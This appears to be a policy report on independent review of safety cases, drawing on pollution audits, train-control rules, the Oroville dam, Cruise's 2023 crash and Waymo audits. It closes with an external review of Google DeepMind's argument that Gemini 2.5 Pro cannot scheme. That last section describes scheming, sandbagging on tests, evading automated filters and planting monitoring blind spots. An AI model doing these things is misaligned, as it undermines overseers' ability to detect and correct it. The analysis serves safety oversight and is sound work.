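Changing who picks the auditor cuts the expected loss from honesty by 90%, and more frequent back-checks multiply the expected penalty for lying by ten. Neither change is enough alone with these figures, but one might be with different figures. For example, if the company still picked the auditor but the chance of a back-check were 30%, the expected penalty would be $300,000 and honesty would be more profitable than lying.

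*Contagious Deregulation* provides some direct evidence of how losing clients affects auditors. It studies auditors who check how organizations spend grants, after a government stopped requiring audits of smaller grants. It reports that the affected auditors struggled to keep their remaining clients and became more lenient toward them. The researchers estimate that the change nearly doubled the disincentive to issue a negative opinion.

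The model leaves out the cost of the work. In Gujarat, an auditor who actually took the samples spent an estimated 26,000 rupees more than one who made up the readings, so a fee that does not cover the work gives the auditor another reason to lie. The model also leaves out conscience and social pressure. In experiments described by the University of Florida (2025), young auditors found it suspicious when a client's managers were uncooperative, but were anxious about following it up. Managers who were deliberately misreporting were more likely to be uncooperative, because they correctly expected this to discourage scrutiny. That pressure would remain even if the regulator picked the auditor, since the auditor must still ask the company's staff for records.

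### From pollution readings to safety arguments

A back-check works well in Gujarat because two people who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar results. Parts of a safety case for an AI system can be checked in the same way, by having a second team rerun a sample of the tests or regrade the answers. A regulator could copy the Gujarat system fairly closely for this kind of evidence.

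Nobody can measure whether a reviewer was right to accept the argument that connects a safety case's evidence to its claim, such as the argument that a model's failure in a set of hacking exercises means it would be no help in a real attack. If a second reviewer disagrees, that does not show which of them is wrong or whether either was dishonest. Comparing their conclusions would at least require them to use the same method, which the consultants in the Independent Foreclosure Review did not do.

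In the model, this reduces the chance that a back-check exposes a softened report. Suppose the regulator back-checks 20% of reviews, but a back-check exposes a softened report only 30% of the time. The expected penalty falls from $200,000 to $60,000, which is still more than the $25,000 an honest reviewer risks when the regulator picks the reviewer. If the company picks, the regulator would have to back-check more than 83% of reviews to outweigh the expected loss of $250,000. Who picks the reviewer therefore matters more when judgments are hard to check.

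Raising the penalty instead would be risky. If a regulator punished reviewers whenever a second opinion differed from theirs, they would have a reason to guess what the next reviewer would say. That would discourage them from reporting problems most reviewers would miss, which might be the most valuable findings. The accuracy bonus in Gujarat also averaged errors across many readings, so one odd result had little effect. A firm that reviews one or two safety cases a year gives the regulator far too few results to tell bias from bad luck.

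Other checks avoid some of these problems. Two teams could review the same argument without seeing each other's work. Short and colleagues treat matching reports from different teams as a sign of reliable auditing, although the teams may share a way of thinking, as at Diablo Canyon. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires the monitor secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could adapt this by planting a known error in the material a reviewer receives. That would test whether the reviewer finds and reports such errors, but not whether it judges well on questions nobody has answered.

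Random assignment is also harder to copy for advanced AI systems, because few firms can assess them. In the first year of the trial, 42 audit firms worked in the two regions, and any of them could measure the same pollutants. Vannutelli's results suggest that independence achieves less when the auditor lacks expertise, so a regulator might do better to draw from a short list of qualified reviewers than from everyone willing to do the work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's affairs. In the factory study, returning auditors reported 4% fewer violations, but that may be acceptable if a new reviewer would need months to understand the system.

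## Rail control systems and dams: independence written into regulation

The nuclear and bank regulators mostly judged a reviewer's independence case by case. US rail and dam regulators wrote their tests of independence into standing rules, so a company can know before any trouble arises who may review its work and what the reviewer must examine.

### The safety plan for automatic train control

Positive train control automatically stops or slows a train if the crew fails to. It has to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, entry into work zones without permission, and movement through a switch set the wrong way. Congress required it on certain passenger and freight lines in 2008, and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) set out the detailed requirements in *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010).

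A railroad may not put such a system into service until FRA certifies it on the basis of a safety plan. The current requirements are in the federal rules for railroad signals, *Rules, Standards, and Instructions Governing the Installation, Inspection, Maintenance, and Repair*, in the Code of Federal Regulations. The plan must include a log of hazards with a maximum frequency for each, a risk assessment, how the railroad will deal with each hazard, and the results of the safety tests.

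The plan is close to a safety case. The Federal Railroad Administration's *PTC Technical Bulletin PTC 14 01* (2020) describes it as the document that "presents the case" that the system prevents those accidents and "presents the safety argument" that it meets the standard for its type. For example, a system added on top of existing signals and not built to FRA's own design principles must cut the risk of the accidents it targets by at least 80%. The burden of proof is also similar, since FRA may conclude that hazards could arise if the railroad does not supply missing safety data on request. But because the regulation fixes the plan's contents in a long list, a railroad could fill in every item without an argument that connects them.

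### When FRA can require an outside assessment

An independent third party must assess the safety plan if FRA concludes that this is necessary. FRA bases the decision on criteria from an older rule for computerized signal systems:

- how far the design and the safety analysis follow recognized standards;
- whether numerical data support the risk estimates;
- how complex the system is, and how far it departs from designs with a record of safe operation;
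- how rigorous the safety analyses are;
- whether testers looked for undiscovered faults, and whether anyone dealt with the faults they found;
- whether any assessment that the supplier or railroad has already commissioned was good enough;
- whether the system meets the other signal rules that apply to it.

FRA can require an independent assessment without first finding an error, since an unusual design could be reason enough. Its power therefore covers precautionary reviews as well as ordered reviews in the strict sense. FRA can limit the assessment to one part of the system. After certification, it can reconsider its approval if it learns of possible error or fraud, or if experience in service casts doubt on an assumption. The system may stay in use in the meantime, but FRA can ultimately revoke the certification and order the railroad to stop running trains wherever the law requires such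 a system.

The regulation defines an independent third party as a technically competent entity that is responsible to the railroad and paid by it, but independent of the system's supplier. A firm is not independent if the supplier owns or controls it, if the two have a common owner, or if it took any part in developing the system. A railroad can ask FRA in advance whether a firm qualifies.

This definition includes no test of the assessor's ties to the railroad, whereas the criteria drafted for Diablo Canyon were mostly about ties to the utility. The omission makes some sense, because the railroad is the supplier's customer and would suffer from an accident. But the railroad is also the one applying for the certificate, so it has a reason to prefer a lenient assessor. The definition would not work at all for a company that builds and operates its own system, as most AI developers do, because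 the assessor would have to be independent of the company it answered to.

The rules on the assessor's work are stricter. The supplier must hand over any document the assessor requests and let the assessor attend design reviews, and FRA staff may accompany the assessor. The assessor examines the supplier's development process, the hazard log, and the analyses of how failed components could cause an accident. The assessor also checks a random sample of safety-critical software modules against the standards, and the sample must be large enough to give confidence in the rest. The supplier may ask the assessor for advice, but the assessor should not help with the design.

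The assessment covers both verification and validation. As the Federal Railroad Administration defines them, verification checks whether the developer built the product correctly, and validation checks whether the requirements would prevent accidents. Software could meet its braking requirements and still fail to stop a train in time if those requirements underestimated the stopping distance.

The assessor's final report must give every party's position on each vulnerability and list any information that someone refused to provide or provided only in part. A reader can therefore see what the company disputed and what the assessor never saw, which readers of Promontory's reports on Standard Chartered could not do. However, the report goes to the railroad, and under the older signal rule FRA gets a copy only if it asks. At Millstone, the NRC received findings at the same time as the company.

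### The failure at Oroville

Oroville Dam in northern California is the tallest dam in the United States, at 770 feet. It has a main spillway, a concrete chute about 3,000 feet long, and an emergency spillway, where water runs over a weir and down a natural hillside. On February 7, 2017, water entered cracks and joints in the chute and lifted part of the concrete slab. The flow then eroded the weak rock underneath.

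The dam's owner, the California Department of Water Resources, closed the gates to inspect the damage and then limited releases, partly to keep the power plant from flooding. The reservoir rose until it ran over the emergency spillway for the first time in the dam's history. The flow was less than 4% of the emergency spillway's stated capacity, but it eroded the hillside toward the weir so quickly that officials ordered about 188,000 people to evacuate on February 12.

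The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses non-federal hydroelectric dams, required the department to hire an independent team to find the causes. The department asked two professional associations for recommendations and accepted all six people they named. It therefore held the contracts without picking the reviewers, an arrangement that none of the nuclear or bank regulators had used.

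The Independent Forensic Team (2018) interviewed more than 75 people, compared the chute with 110 others designed in the same period, and set up its own email address for anyone with information. It had planned to show the department a draft for fact-checking, but decided against it to protect its independence and because the draft might become public too early. FERC did not see a draft either, which mattered because the team went on to criticize FERC's system of reviews. The team lost a useful check by not sharing drafts, since at Diablo Canyon some of PG&E's comments on the drafts had corrected misunderstandings.

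### Why decades of reviews missed the weakness

Since 1965, federal rules had required owners to hire independent consultants to inspect their dams every five years. Consultants reviewed Oroville about every five years from 1973 through 2014. The Independent Forensic Team called them reputable and gave several reasons why they had missed the danger.

The chute's main flaws dated from its construction. Drainpipes protruded into the slab and made it thinner above them. Only about 8% of the other designs had drains like this, and none lost as much of the slab's thickness. The concrete cracked above the pipes almost immediately, and in 1969 an observer described the large flows from the drains as "mystifying." Later inspectors came to regard the cracks and the flows as normal.

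The five-year reviews concentrated on what had changed since the previous review, so they could miss a flaw that had been there from the start. The forensic team found descriptions cut and pasted from report to report. It found no record that anyone had ever reviewed the slab's design, construction and performance in detail. The consultants' 2014 report included drawings of the slab, but the team saw no evidence that anyone had studied them.

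A mistaken belief about the rock lasted in a similar way:

1. Before construction, geologists found areas where the rock was weathered to a depth of tens of feet. Their 1962 report warned that weathered rock would erode faster. The final geological report left out the detailed borehole logs.
2. In 2005, after outside groups questioned the safety of the emergency spillway, a department memorandum concluded that its bedrock would not erode. The borehole logs attached to the memorandum pointed the other way. FERC received it and, as far as the forensic team knew, did not notice the contradiction.
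3. In 2009 a department study relied on the memorandum and assumed that only 3 to 4 feet of material could wash away. A table in the same study listed soil and weathered rock as deep as 36.5 feet.
4. In 2014 a group that met to identify ways the dam might fail accepted that the rock was resistant to erosion.

The 2014 group identified essentially the same chute failure that began in 2017, but ruled it out because it did not expect the erosion to reach the gates and release the reservoir. The forensic team thought this prediction might have been right. But the group mainly considered uncontrolled releases of the whole reservoir, so it gave little weight to a failure that could force an evacuation without such a release.

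The reviewers may also have lacked the right expertise. The forensic team thought it likely that no real spillway specialist had played a significant part in designing, inspecting or repairing the spillways before 2017. The rules were vague about how thorough a five-year review should be, and owners treated the reviews as comprehensive without paying for comprehensive work. At Oroville, the favorable reports made the department more confident in its dam.

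The forensic team believed that a thorough review of the original records would probably have exposed the danger. The team acknowledged that this is easy to claim in hindsight, but the borehole logs had been in the files all along. The explanations for missing it have little to do with the consultants' loyalty to the department, because even a consultant with no ties to a dam's owner can copy the geology section from the last report.

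### FERC's 2021 rule

FERC also convened a panel to examine its own program. The panel's report (FERC, 2018) recommended improvements to the five-year reviews. In December 2021 the agency issued a rule, *Safety of Water Power Projects and Project Works* (2022), which took effect in April 2022.

| | Before | Under the 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The owner submitted one consultant's résumé | The owner proposes a whole team at least 180 days ahead, and FERC must approve it in writing |
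| Qualifications | The consultant needed an engineering license and ten years' experience with dams | The lead consultant still does, and the team together must cover every technical field the project involves |
| Independence | The consultant could not have worked for the owner in the past two years | The same limit covers the whole team, and nobody may evaluate their own earlier work on the project |
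| Depth | The same type of inspection every five years | A comprehensive assessment every ten years, with a narrower inspection midway |
| Earlier reports | Consultants could incorporate them by reference and describe only what had changed | Each report must stand on its own |

In the comprehensive assessment, the team must study the dam's as-built drawings, monitoring data and existing engineering analyses, search for ways the dam could fail, and estimate the risks. FERC can reject a lead consultant for good cause, for instance if it has rejected one of that person's reports in the past five years.

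Dam owners and consultants asked whether a team could read an earlier analysis and just state that it agreed. FERC replied that the team must give a clear reason for agreeing. This requirement is the most direct response to the copying at Oroville. However, a team can write a plausible reason without redoing a calculation, and FERC's staff must be able to recognize when that has happened.

Some commenters feared that the independence test would shrink an already small pool of consultants. FERC answered that it would apply the test narrowly, to stop people from reviewing work they had substantially contributed to. It also refused to limit inspections to the parts of a project that seemed most hazardous, because the hazard could change. That decision fits what happened at Oroville, where the spillways had received less attention than the dam.

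Over several decades, FERC had exempted some projects from the reviews, and it had not consistently reconsidered those exemptions as engineering practice changed. It proposed to cancel all the exemptions and make owners reapply. After the hydropower industry's trade association objected, FERC kept the exemptions and gave itself the power to cancel them one at a time.

The requirements had not changed by early 2025, when FERC sought comments on renewing the paperwork for them, according to PolicyRisk's *Agency Asks Public To Review Unchanged Paperwork Requirements*. FERC (2025) has since asked whether owners could carry out some maintenance, repairs and upgrades without its approval in each case. That inquiry does not amend the rules on consultants, but the repairs at Oroville are a reason for caution. The department treated its 2009 and 2013 repairs to the chute as routine maintenance and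 did not submit them to regulators. The forensic team judged that the repairs over the years had been ineffective and had possibly weakened the slab.

### Relying on earlier approvals

The rail rule still allows some of the reliance on earlier work that FERC has restricted. A railroad's safety plan can use an approval that FRA gave to another railroad for the same type of system if the plan documents every difference from the approved version. The approval lasts five years, or indefinitely if FRA certifies at least one system under it in that time and does not revoke the certification.

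This saves each railroad from proving the same design again. But a mistake in the original approval would not show up as a difference, just as the flaws in Oroville's chute did not show up as changes. An outside assessor who examined the supplier's analyses and software might find the mistake, but only if FRA had required an assessment.

The rail rule deals better with hazards that the safety plan did not anticipate. A single occurrence is enough to require action, and the railroad must notify FRA and the supplier within 15 days. A similar rule at Oroville might have made the department explain the drain flows to its regulators in 1969, while the flows still seemed strange, but only if someone had first recognized them as a hazard.

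## Automated vehicles: safety cases and outside reviews after crashes

After Oroville, federal regulators made the dam's owner hire outside investigators picked by two professional associations. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), chose its own reviewers after one of its driverless cars dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in 2023. The reviewers worked quickly and criticized the company bluntly, but they left open several questions that mattered to its regulators.

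### The crash and what Cruise told officials

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, the human driver of a Nissan hit a pedestrian in downtown San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived, and the driver of the Nissan fled.

According to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, early news stories blamed Cruise for the whole accident. The report says Cruise's executives concentrated on correcting those stories, and showed reporters a video that ended just before the Cruise car reached the woman. Cruise attached the report to its *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024), which it submitted to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the agency that regulates paid rides in driverless cars.

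On October 3 Cruise briefed the mayor's office, the federal auto safety regulator (the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, or NHTSA), and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging because they planned to play a full 45-second video and let it "speak for itself." In all three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly.

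What an agency learned depended largely on the quality of a video call. The video played properly that afternoon for the city's police, fire and transport officials. One of them asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath it, and Cruise's staff said that it had.

Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day, but its written crash reports were incomplete. Companies must describe what happened before, during and after a crash within one day, and update the report on the tenth day. Cruise left the dragging out of both reports and first described it in an update on November 3.

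On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to run cars without a driver, though Cruise could still test cars with a human behind the wheel. The DMV had learned about the dragging from another agency and accused Cruise of failing to disclose it. Cruise soon stopped driverless service in every city and recalled the software in 950 vehicles.

### The two reviews Cruise commissioned

Cruise hired Quinn Emanuel the day after the suspension to establish what the company had told regulators, other officials and the press. Cruise gave the firm unlimited access to staff and records, and the firm collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. It finished its report on January 24, 2024, three months after it started.

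The engineering firm Exponent examined why the car had moved and found that it had correctly detected and tracked the pedestrian before the impact but then classified the collision as a side impact, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). After a side impact, the software could make the car pull over instead of staying where it was. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reported that the car had also lost sight of the woman and failed to recognize that it was already in the lane next to the curb. Exponent thought a human driver would have done better.

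Between them, the two firms answered some questions much more fully than others.

| Question | What the reviewers found | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the car drag the woman? | It misread the collision and tried to pull over | Cruise redacted parts of Exponent's report, so outsiders could not check all of the analysis |
| Did Cruise know about the dragging before it briefed regulators? | Yes, more than 100 employees had been informed | Which of them had looked at the photographs from the scene |
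| What did Cruise show the DMV? | It probably played, or tried to play, the full video | A forensic search could not establish which video it had shown |
| Did Cruise offer to show the CPUC the video? | An employee said he had, and internal messages from later that month supported him | A CPUC analyst stated in a sworn declaration that he had not |
| Did anyone intend to mislead regulators? | The evidence reviewed so far did not establish it | Quinn Emanuel had not interviewed any regulators and was still reviewing documents |

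Quinn Emanuel blamed Cruise's managers for poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and said the company had brought the suspension on itself. Eleven employees involved directly or indirectly in the briefings left the company.

Quinn Emanuel was less informative about GM, which owned about 79% of Cruise. The firm's joint clients were Cruise and two GM companies. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not mention GM's. Quinn Emanuel wrote in a footnote that Cruise largely operated independently of GM. That may be true, but one of the clients had an interest in the matter, and the report gives readers little evidence to check the claim.

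Cruise also made the review harder by laying off staff before it was finished. According to notes from an earlier internal inquiry, one worker who monitored the cars remotely had seen this car "already pulling over to the side." Quinn Emanuel learned of this worker and a colleague only after the layoffs in December, and could interview neither of them. The firm also could not interview four contractors who had been at the scene. Some of the people it approached refused after losing their jobs, and others did not respond. The firm did not consider the missing interviews essential, but they could have helped establish how early Cruise knew that the car had moved. A regulator that orders a review can require the company to keep such witnesses available until the reviewer has spoken to them.

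### The federal consent order

NHTSA and Cruise settled the matter of the incomplete crash reports in September 2024. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise had to:

- pay a penalty of $1.5 million;
- submit a plan for better crash reporting within 60 days and revise it in response to reasonable feedback from NHTSA;
- report every 90 days on where and how much its cars drove, changes to their software, their traffic violations, and the measures it used to judge their safety;
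- meet NHTSA every 90 days, with GM's representatives present.

The order was to last two years, and NHTSA could extend it by a third.

The order did not require an outside reviewer. Cruise, the company whose reporting had failed, checked the extent of condition itself. It had searched its earlier crash reports for similar omissions and found four reports that needed more detail. The order records Cruise's assurance that this search was reasonable and in good faith. The order also had no hold point. Cruise had to report on the benchmarks it would meet before expanding, but it chose those benchmarks itself.

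In 2015 Fiat Chrysler agreed to have an independent monitor, approved by NHTSA, track how it handled recalls. No authority appears to have required Cruise to use a reviewer approved by a regulator. The CPUC came closest in January 2024, when one of its judges directed Cruise to submit the Quinn Emanuel report with a proposed settlement and to produce a witness who knew the report firsthand. By then, the firm had nearly finished its work on questions that its clients had set.

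Cruise never regained its California permit, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi service in late 2024. The DMV therefore never had to decide whether the company's reviews justified lifting the suspension.

### How independent an assessor must be under UL 4600

UL 4600 is a voluntary safety standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, first published in 2020. It lists the topics a safety case has to address, along with pitfalls that the people writing the case might overlook. It does not set a driving test or a maximum crash rate.

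Under the standard, the company audits its own safety case against the list, and an independent assessor examines whether the case is adequate, including whether the evidence supports the arguments. The assessor must be independent of the people who developed the product and wrote the safety case, but can work for the company.

An internal assessor with a separate line of management can stop engineers from approving their own work, but offers less protection when the pressure comes from the top of the company. At Cruise, senior executives decided to focus on the Nissan's role in the crash, and an internal assessor would have worked for them. UL 4600 was written for routine product development, and its test of independence is too weak for a company whose managers have lost a regulator's trust.

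### The rules in late 2026

California revised its rules for automated vehicles on April 28, 2026. A company that wants to deploy driverless cars must now give the DMV a comprehensive description of its safety case. The safety case must show that the driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The description must cover 14 core elements, including how the company investigates incidents and finds their root causes.

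California's DMV does not require companies to submit all the evidence behind the argument, because it can be "highly technical and voluminous" (*Final Statement of Reasons*). This spares the agency from reading thousands of test results, but a description can make a weak test sound strong. The DMV also declined to prescribe a single standard, so companies can choose whether to use UL 4600. When it reviews the safety case, the DMV can ask for more information and may consult outside experts. The deployment rules set no criteria for these experts' independence.

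The DMV gained more ways to respond to an incident. Under the old rules it could only suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). When Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the agency had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. It can now limit how many cars operate, where and at what hours, or require a human in the vehicle. It can also make a company identify every incident of the same type, which helps show how widespread a fault is.

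The new deployment rules in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* do not expressly let the agency order a company to undergo an outside review. A company under restriction submits data on how it has dealt with the deficiencies, and the DMV lifts the restriction once it is satisfied. The DMV could perhaps refuse to lift the restriction without an independent report. It would then have to negotiate who chose the reviewer and what the reviewer could see, because the rules cover neither.

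In January 2025, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary federal program. Applicants would have needed an independent assessment of their safety case and of how they managed safety. The assessors would have been brought in before a crash, when they might prevent one, but a company that expected a bad assessment could have stayed out. After an incident, NHTSA can demand information and open an investigation, and it can obtain an outside monitor by agreement, as it did with Fiat Chrysler.

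Britain relies more on public officials. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company legally responsible for how each authorized vehicle drives, and the government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. Regulators will be able to demand information, issue notices requiring a company to correct a breach, fine it, and suspend or withdraw its authorization. The act also provides for government inspectors who, much like air accident investigators, investigate incidents to reduce future risks rather than to assign blame.

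A British regulator might be able to use a compliance notice to require an outside review, but the act contains no express power like the FCA's power to require a skilled person's report. Using public inspectors prevents a company from choosing its own reviewer, but the government has to pay for inspectors with enough expertise to understand the driving software.

None of these regimes gives a regulator a clear, ready-made power to impose a third-party review after a crash. Under the railroad rules, by contrast, the Federal Railroad Administration can require an outside assessment of a train control system's safety plan without the railroad's agreement.

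### What auditors checked at Waymo

Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, has invited outside audits without waiting for an order. In November 2025 it announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited two of its programs over several months. Waymo (2025) describes what the auditors did:

- For the safety case program, they read Waymo's policies on how staff write claims, identify evidence and manage the process. They also interviewed staff to check that Waymo applied these policies consistently.
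- For the remote assistance program, in which human agents give cars information about confusing situations, they reviewed training and working practices and spent several days observing operations.

TÜV SÜD concluded that Waymo's safety case program followed an industry guide to assessing safety cases and met an international standard for assurance cases. It had already reviewed a third program in 2024, covering how Waymo works with police and firefighters (Waymo, 2024).

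These were audits of procedures. An auditor can confirm that Waymo has a sound method for linking claims to evidence without deciding whether the evidence for a particular claim is good enough. For instance, Waymo's engineers might always follow a rule to justify every simulated crash test, even though the simulator underestimates how often pedestrians step off the curb. Waymo does not describe TÜV SÜD testing the driving software or judging whether the cars were safe enough.

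The benchmarks also came partly from the industry. A consortium of automated-vehicle companies wrote the guides that TÜV SÜD used for both programs, and Waymo's head of safety best practices said in 2024 that the company had spent years contributing to such guidance. People who build the cars are unlikely to write a guide that their own companies could not meet, though they may well know best what makes a good procedure.

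In December 2025, a month after the announcement, a large power outage in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo later updated the cars to handle such outages better. A company can follow good practice and still handle some situations badly, so the incident does not show that the audit was wrong. But anyone who took the audit as evidence of how the cars would perform in an emergency misunderstood it, much as people misunderstood PwC's assessments of Facebook.

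### Should the company or the regulator choose the reviewer?

Speed is the best argument for letting the company commission the review. Exponent's report was ready on December 12, 2023, ten weeks after the crash. At Diablo Canyon, just choosing a leader and a plan for the review took about four months from the NRC's order. Engineers who need to fix a dangerous fault cannot wait that long, and Cruise had developed a software fix by early November.

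The public had less need for a quick review once Cruise's cars were off the road. The suspension worked as a hold point, so any further delay would have harmed mainly Cruise. A regulator can let the company start finding and fixing the fault immediately while the regulator takes time to approve someone to check the result.

Cruise might have been less open with a reviewer who reported directly to the DMV than it was with Quinn Emanuel, which worked under attorney-client privilege. That privilege lets a company keep its lawyers' advice confidential. Cruise's openness benefited the public because the company released the findings and outside experts could use them. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher, based an analysis of the crash mostly on the two reports. Still, a regulator can order a company to open its records, as the NRC did at Diablo Canyon, so full access need not depend on whom the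 reviewer works for.

Cruise's control over the questions limited the reviews more. Quinn Emanuel said it had not examined the safety of Cruise's cars or the company's safety processes, and left that work to people with engineering expertise. Exponent's published report explained one crash. The DMV needed to know whether the failures behind that crash could cause different ones, and neither report was designed to answer this. A company also set the terms of the outside investigation into the 2026 breach at Hugging Face, an AI platform.

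Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone meant to mislead regulators. This was the finding that mattered most to Cruise's reputation, and later events weakened it too. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. This admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's report, which attributed the omissions to bad judgment. However, companies have reasons to settle besides guilt, and the firm had presented its conclusion as provisional.

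A reviewer approved by the DMV would have been better placed to decide whether Cruise's cars could return to the road, but a poor judge of what Cruise showed the DMV on October 3, because the DMV was a party to that dispute. A reviewer chosen by neither side, with the power to question both, would have had a better chance of settling it.

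## Outside reviews of frontier AI safety cases

Outside reviewers of advanced AI models have examined the safety arguments themselves, whereas TÜV SÜD checked how Waymo writes its safety cases but did not judge whether the cars were safe enough. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, is one of the most detailed of these reviews. In it, a team of six analyzed an argument that Google DeepMind had published in 2025 about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro.

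### The argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need two abilities. One is stealth, the ability to act without its overseers noticing, at the level of the most skilled humans. The other is basic situational awareness, which means knowing that it is an AI model in a particular setting and being able to use that knowledge.
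2. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on tests of both abilities, so it lacks at least one of them.

Because harm would require both abilities, the conclusion still holds if the tests are wrong about one of them. But if step 1 is wrong and a model with mediocre stealth could cause severe harm, the model could be dangerous even if every test result is correct.

Google DeepMind based its view of stealth mainly on a comparison with employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to commit sabotage.

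The reviewers thought this argument was unusually explicit for a public defense of an AI model. Google DeepMind had also released its tests and listed many of the argument's weaknesses itself.

### Four person-months of work

Each reviewer worked about one day a week for three months, which came to about four person-months in total. Google DeepMind clarified the intended scope of its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers relied on published documents. They adapted a method that safety engineers use in other industries:

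- Reading. Each reviewer read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts before the group discussed it, so that nobody's opinion would steer the others.
- Scope. They asked which decision the safety case supported, what harm it ruled out, and for which system, setting and period.
- System model. They drew up a model of a deployed AI system with 11 components, including its memory, the software tools it can use, its monitors and the people who approve its work. Google DeepMind had mainly tested one of the 11, the language model itself.
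- Risk pathways. They worked out how such a system could cause severe harm. For example, a model that helps to write monitoring software could leave a blind spot for a more capable successor to exploit. An engineer could also give an AI agent too much access by mistake, in which case it could do great damage without scheming at all.
- Defeaters. Two reviewers each searched one branch of the argument for reasons to doubt it, then criticized each other's work.
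- Evidence. They judged how strongly each test result supported the claim attached to it.
- Counter-cases. They built three arguments that the main claim was unjustified. One attacked the tests and another the reliance on human oversight. The last objected that Google DeepMind had offered evidence about its model but none about its procedures or safety culture.

The reviewers aimed to show that the system was unsafe, because its developers had presumably looked for reasons to think it was safe. Cygna's witnesses had described the opposite aim at Comanche Peak.

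The reviewers noted many of the problems on their first reading that they later analyzed in detail. With closer contact, they could have sent the safety case back then and asked for the missing documents. Instead, they spent much of their time reconstructing what those documents might have contained.

### What Google DeepMind left undefined

Google DeepMind did not define severe harm in the safety case. In another paper, its researchers described severe harm as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers had to choose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

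The safety case also covered "internal deployment" without making clear whether that meant use by Google DeepMind's researchers or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs products such as Search, Android and Chrome. A model with access to those products could do far more damage than one confined to a laboratory.

Google DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for the near future, including for immediate successors within four months, but it named no measurable change that would invalidate the safety case. The safety case relied on the model lacking certain abilities, and the company's engineers were working to improve some of them, because a model that plans well and understands its situation is more useful.

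The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. The company cited it in the documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro but later called its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers applied the standards for a deployment decision. If the document was research, some of their criticisms matter less, such as the lack of a hazard log and numerical risk targets. The missing definitions matter either way, because without them readers cannot tell exactly what Google DeepMind was claiming.

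### How much the tests supported

Google DeepMind ran 11 tests of situational awareness. In nine of them, the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers therefore counted the 11 as about three distinct tests.

To weigh a result, they asked how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model without situational awareness fails a test 95% of the time, while a model with it fails 50% of the time because it uses the tools badly or underperforms on purpose. A failure is then 1.9 times as likely if the model lacks situational awareness, which would raise someone's confidence that the model lacks it from 50% to about 66%. Nine independent failures would raise the odds to more than 300 to 1 (1.9⁹). If all nine tests measure the same thing, though, the nine failures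 may be little stronger evidence than one.

The reviewers gave no figures of their own because they thought any would be too subjective. In their judgment, the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the two abilities on these tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use. Two of the five stealth tests mattered most, one on covering its tracks and one on evading an automated filter. Google DeepMind acknowledged that the model might have been sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on the tests, but had no way to rule this out.

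A broader objection was that systems capable of severe harm typically need a failure probability of around one in a billion, which testing alone cannot demonstrate. Showing such a rate with 95% confidence would take about three billion independent trials without a failure. By that standard, no developer could justify deploying a frontier model on test results alone. The reviewers likewise wrote that the gaps they found reflected the state of the field.

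### Do the counter-examples work?

Google DeepMind's argument depends on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers answered with two software failures:

- On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. Estimated losses in the UK alone were $2 billion or more.
- On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. The losses exceeded $460 million.

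CrowdStrike meets the reviewers' own test, but Knight Capital does not, because its losses were less than half of their $1 billion threshold. Taken literally, Google DeepMind's claim rules out any case that meets the test, so the CrowdStrike case refutes it.

The idea behind the claim is harder to refute with accidents, because nobody at CrowdStrike was trying to crash computers. The outage shows that ordinary checks sometimes let a harmful change through, but a scheming model would have to find such a gap on purpose and might be noticed while looking. But a model that writes thousands of changes has many chances, and a harmful change that looks like an honest mistake needs little concealment. The outage makes it less plausible that only top human-level stealth would be enough, but it doesn't show how much would be. Google DeepMind could also reply that a computer outage does not significantly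 harm humanity, and neither side can settle that point without a definition of severe harm.

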